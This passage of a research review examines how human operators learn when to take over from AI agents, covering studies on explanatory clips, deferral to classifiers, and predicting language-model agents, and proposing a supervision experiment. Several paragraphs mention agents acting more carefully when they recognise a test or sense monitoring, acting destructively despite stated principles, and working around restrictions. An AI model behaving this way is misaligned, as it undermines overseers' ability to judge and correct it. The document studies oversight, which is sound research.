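*"Trust me on this" Explaining Agent Behavior to a Human Terminator* (Menkes, Hallak and Amir, 2025) treats supervision as a decision problem. An agent follows its policy, and at any step the operator can stop it and follow her own policy for h steps, at a penalty of c. She has to accept all the agent's mistakes if she never takes over, but the agent is of little use to her if she takes over constantly. Both policies are fixed, so the team can do better only if she chooses better moments to step in.

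For a single takeover, this setup implies a simple rule. Let V_agent(s) be the expected future reward if the agent stays in control from state s, and V_takeover(s) the expected reward if she acts for h steps and then hands control back. She should take over if

V_takeover(s) − V_agent(s) > c.

If the car would earn 4 points by itself and 9 with her help, taking over is worthwhile when the penalty for doing so is 2 points but not when it is 6. So besides knowing what the car will do, she has to judge how many points its mistake would lose and whether she would drive any better.

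Menkes and colleagues propose three scores for choosing clips that prepare her for this decision. Two of them involve training programs to estimate the agent's Q-values from the clips alone. One score rewards clips that make these estimates less uncertain, and the other rewards clips that bring them close to estimates from all the recordings. The third score, which the researchers tested on people, uses a program that learns to imitate the agent from the clips in a summary S:

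Score(S) = (1/|D|) Σ log P_S(a | s).

D is a set of states and actions from other recordings, and P_S(a | s) is the probability that the imitator gives to the agent's real action. A state where this probability is 0.8 contributes −0.22, and one where it is 0.1 contributes −2.30. There are too many possible summaries to check, so a genetic algorithm repeatedly combines parts of the best ones it has found.

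None of these scores includes the cost of a takeover, its length or the operator's ability. The third score gives as much weight to predicting the car on an empty road as in an emergency. Yet Menkes and colleagues point out that a car's needless lane changes on an open road, however common, are irrelevant to the decision to take over. A score that measured the quality of the operator's takeovers would fit their formal model better.

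The main study had 160 participants and used a simulated car with a deliberate fault. The car drove well in three of the four lanes, but in the leftmost lane it either only accelerated or only slowed down. Participants watched a five-episode summary that had either a high or a low score. They then saw pairs of paused scenes and chose the one in which they would take control. In the five pairs that had a correct answer, people who had seen the high-scoring summary chose correctly more often (p = 0.02).

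This is evidence that well-chosen clips can teach people where an agent needs help. But participants had to take over in one scene of every pair, so the test could not distinguish sensible supervisors from people who would take over all the time. The study also did not compare the high-scoring clips with random clips or critical states. In Huang and colleagues' study, seeing critical states had led people to take over more from the worse of two driving agents, but nobody seems to have compared the two methods directly.

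In an earlier pilot, participants had to pick out the agent they had seen in a summary. If the summary contained collisions, they tended to choose an agent that collided, regardless of its speed or lane changes. The imitating program would have used all of this information, so it may be a poor model of people who have just watched a crash.

### People who know the rule and don't follow it

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested whether examples improve people's decisions about when to rely on an AI. In this study, mentioned earlier, only half the participants described the AI's strengths and weaknesses accurately. The simulated AI answered questions about Wikipedia passages on 11 topics, such as films or football. It was always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

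The researchers assumed that a person starts with her own rule for when to rely on the AI. She follows it unless a question is similar to a teaching example, when she applies that example's lesson instead. Their program chose the examples that would most reduce this modelled person's mistakes. Fifty people worked through nine of these examples. They answered each question, saw the correct answer and the AI's, and compared two related questions, one where the lesson applied and one where it did not. They then wrote down a rule, such as "the AI is bad at football".

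In the test, the people who had been taught could answer each of 15 new questions themselves or hand it to the AI without seeing its answer. Their own rules stayed on the screen. Another 50 people received no teaching but could see the AI's answer before deciding. The two groups scored almost the same overall, at 58.2 and 57.6 out of 100. The taught group did better on questions they answered themselves (67.6 against 57.6) but worse on questions they handed to the AI (50.7 against 57.8), perhaps because the untaught group could use the AI whenever its answer matched their own.

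The 25 people who wrote accurate rules may have done no better than chance at choosing which questions to hand over to the AI. The AI was right on seven of the 15 questions, so someone who handed over questions at random would score about 46.7 on the ones handed over. These people scored 53.4, with a margin of error of 6.7. They would have scored far higher if they had followed their rules. They knew where the AI failed and had their written rules in front of them, yet they still gave it many questions it could not answer. They scored higher overall than people with inaccurate rules (62.8 against 53.5), but mostly because they did better on the questions they answered themselves.

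A supervisor could fail in the same way. She might know that her car handles unmarked crossings badly and still leave it in control because taking over takes effort. More examples would not help her much, but a warning at the crossing might, because she would not have to recall what she had learned and apply it in time.

The study also included two topics that the teaching had not covered. People scored 43.0 on questions they handed over from these topics and 51.4 on those from familiar topics, but the study had too few questions to rule out chance.

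In simulations, learners fell 13.5 percentage points short of the best possible accuracy when the teaching program had no information about where they made mistakes, and 6.4 points short when it did. A clip of a car braking late on ice might be a good reason for an experienced winter driver to take over, but not for a novice who would brake even later.

### What changes with language-model agents

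Most of the agents in these experiments acted for a few minutes at most and had only a few possible moves. Language-model agents now carry out tasks that would take a person days. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report results from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. They use the time horizon, which is how long a task takes a skilled person when a model completes tasks of that length half the time. They conclude that public models' abilities relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

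ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the estimated doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% under different assumptions. The horizons themselves were less certain, and one kind of error could move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Whatever the exact figures, few operators could review every step of a task that would take a person days.

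Short clips work badly for long tasks because a mistake and its consequences can be far apart. Suppose a coding agent takes 2,000 steps, misreads an instruction at step 100 and deletes the wrong files at step 1,800. A clip of 40 steps, the length Amir and Amir used, could show either the cause or the damage but not both. A useful example would have to show the instruction, the misreading and the deletion together and leave out most of the steps in between. Someone would have to decide what caused the deletion, so the example would include an explanation that might be wrong.

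Methods that use Q-values have a more basic problem, which is that a language model gives the probability of each possible next piece of text but doesn't usually estimate the future reward from each action. Another model could supply these estimates, but it would make errors of its own. Even perfect estimates would be of little use to HIGHLIGHTS, which selects moments with a large gap in value between the best and worst actions. An agent with access to someone's files can almost always delete something important, so nearly every step would count as critical. The entropy of the language model's probabilities is also hard to interpret, because they may be spread across many ways of writing the same command.

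The methods based on reward weights need a list of the features that matter to the agent. A coding agent may weigh speed, tidiness, the user's instructions, the risk of breaking something, and many other considerations that nobody has listed. Without the list, a program cannot work out what a clip reveals about the weights.

Similarity to a known example is also an unreliable guide to what an agent will do. Angell and colleagues found that a small change of wording can greatly alter the chance of a harmful answer. An operator who expects an agent to repeat what it did in the most similar example may therefore be wrong, even if the two requests look almost identical. Showing her the agent's responses to several wordings of one request would at least teach her how much its behaviour varies, but it would take time she could spend on other tasks.

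Developers also replace language models often, so an operator may have to relearn an agent's habits before she has made much use of her examples. Solomon and colleagues' method could show her what has changed, but it needs a reliable score for both versions in every situation. The DISAGREEMENTS method, which compares two agents step by step, would find too many differences because two models rarely write exactly the same text. A developer would first have to decide which differences matter, such as whether the agent asks permission before it spends money.

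If an agent behaves more carefully when it recognises a test, examples from tests will make it look safer than it is in ordinary use. Anthropic tried to reduce this problem in Petri. Records of ordinary use would be a better source of examples, but they may contain private data, and an agent could still act differently if it saw signs that someone was reading the records.

People can't rely on asking a model what it would do. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that models can agree with moral principles on a test of dilemmas and still act destructively as agents with conflicting goals. They can also predict an opponent's next move in words but fail to adapt their own play to it.

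### How well people predict these systems

Few studies measure how well people predict what language-model agents will do. There seems to be no study in which people saw examples of an agent's long tasks and then predicted its behaviour in new ones. Sanchez and colleagues say that results from studies of mental models are hard to compare because the methods vary so much, from interviews to drawings and prediction tests.

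The closest large experiment tested how well people predict single decisions. In *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms*, Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues (2026) tested 1,250 people on 25 algorithms that ranked political posts on social media. Each participant studied a feed from one algorithm, practised with feedback, and then predicted which of two new posts it would rank higher. The researchers theorise that people can predict an algorithm if its rule comes readily to mind, forms a single idea, and matches in meaning what the algorithm actually applies.

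People did best when an algorithm met all three conditions, and their accuracy was close to chance when it did not. One algorithm that met them ranked posts by writing quality, as judged by GPT-4o. Another counted words such as "I" and "my", which is a much simpler calculation, but few people would think of it. A third favoured well-written posts among those with many likes and badly written posts among the rest, which does not form a single idea.

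The researchers themselves decided which algorithms met each condition, and they admit that some were contrived. They made several algorithms fail the third condition by adding random noise, which would have made them harder to predict under any theory. Still, the results suggest a limit to what examples can teach. An operator can probably learn from a few transcripts that an agent asks before it deletes files. But if the agent asks only when the file name contains a date, she may never notice the pattern, and stating the rule would help her more than showing her another transcript.

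Language models' behavior has at least some regularities to learn. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026), a statistical model fitted to some of a language model's responses explained 60% to 90% of the variation in others. More capable language models were also more consistent across settings, so predicting them required less information about each one. But a program found these patterns in answers to structured questions about probabilities and decisions, and it is unclear whether a person could find them by reading an agent's work.

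Users sometimes start with basic misconceptions. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) found that several scientists thought of ChatGPT as a search engine, and some believed it could calculate like a calculator. The study proposes asking users how often a model will succeed at different programming tasks and comparing their answers with its actual success rate. This would be a simple test of whether users' trust is calibrated, though it wouldn't show whether they know what an agent does when it fails.

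*Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) used a more demanding test, but with scripted agents in a grid world. People watched three runs and the beginning of another, then predicted the agent's next five steps. Nobody could predict a coding agent's exact commands, so participants in a similar test could instead predict whether the agent will run the code's tests, ask for permission or work around a restriction.

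### Testing prediction and supervision together

To settle the dispute, researchers would have to measure how well the same people predict and supervise the agent, before and after it changes. They could let a coding agent work on tasks that take several hours in a closed test environment and save its state at many points. One group of operators would study random transcripts, another would study failures paired with similar successes, and a third would practise predicting the agent's behaviour and receive feedback. A control group would spend the same time reading about the tasks and the agent's overall success rate.

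Everyone would then see saved points from unfamiliar kinds of task, predict what the agent does next, and decide whether to step in. To find out which takeovers were worthwhile, the researchers would continue the task from each point many times, with and without the operator's intervention, and weigh the difference in results against the operator's time. This would penalise both needless and missed takeovers, which Menkes and colleagues' paired scenes could not do. If the trained groups predicted the agent better than the control group but supervised it no better, the gap that Mozannar and colleagues found would also apply to agents, and developers should put more effort into warnings during the task.

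The researchers would next replace the agent with a newer version that succeeds more often but fails at some tasks the old one could do. Half of each group would hear only that the agent had changed, and the other half would also see the two versions side by side where their results differed most. If the trained operators who saw no comparison then did worse than the control group, the old examples would now be harming their performance, as an outdated rule did for the workers studied by Bansal and colleagues.

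Some of the saved points should come from runs in which the agent had no sign that anyone was watching. If operators who learned from monitored runs predicted the agent's behavior well in those runs but badly in unmonitored ones, no selection of monitored recordings would be enough to prepare them. In a final session, people should supervise the agent live for several hours, so that they have to notice when there is a decision to make without a pause to alert them.
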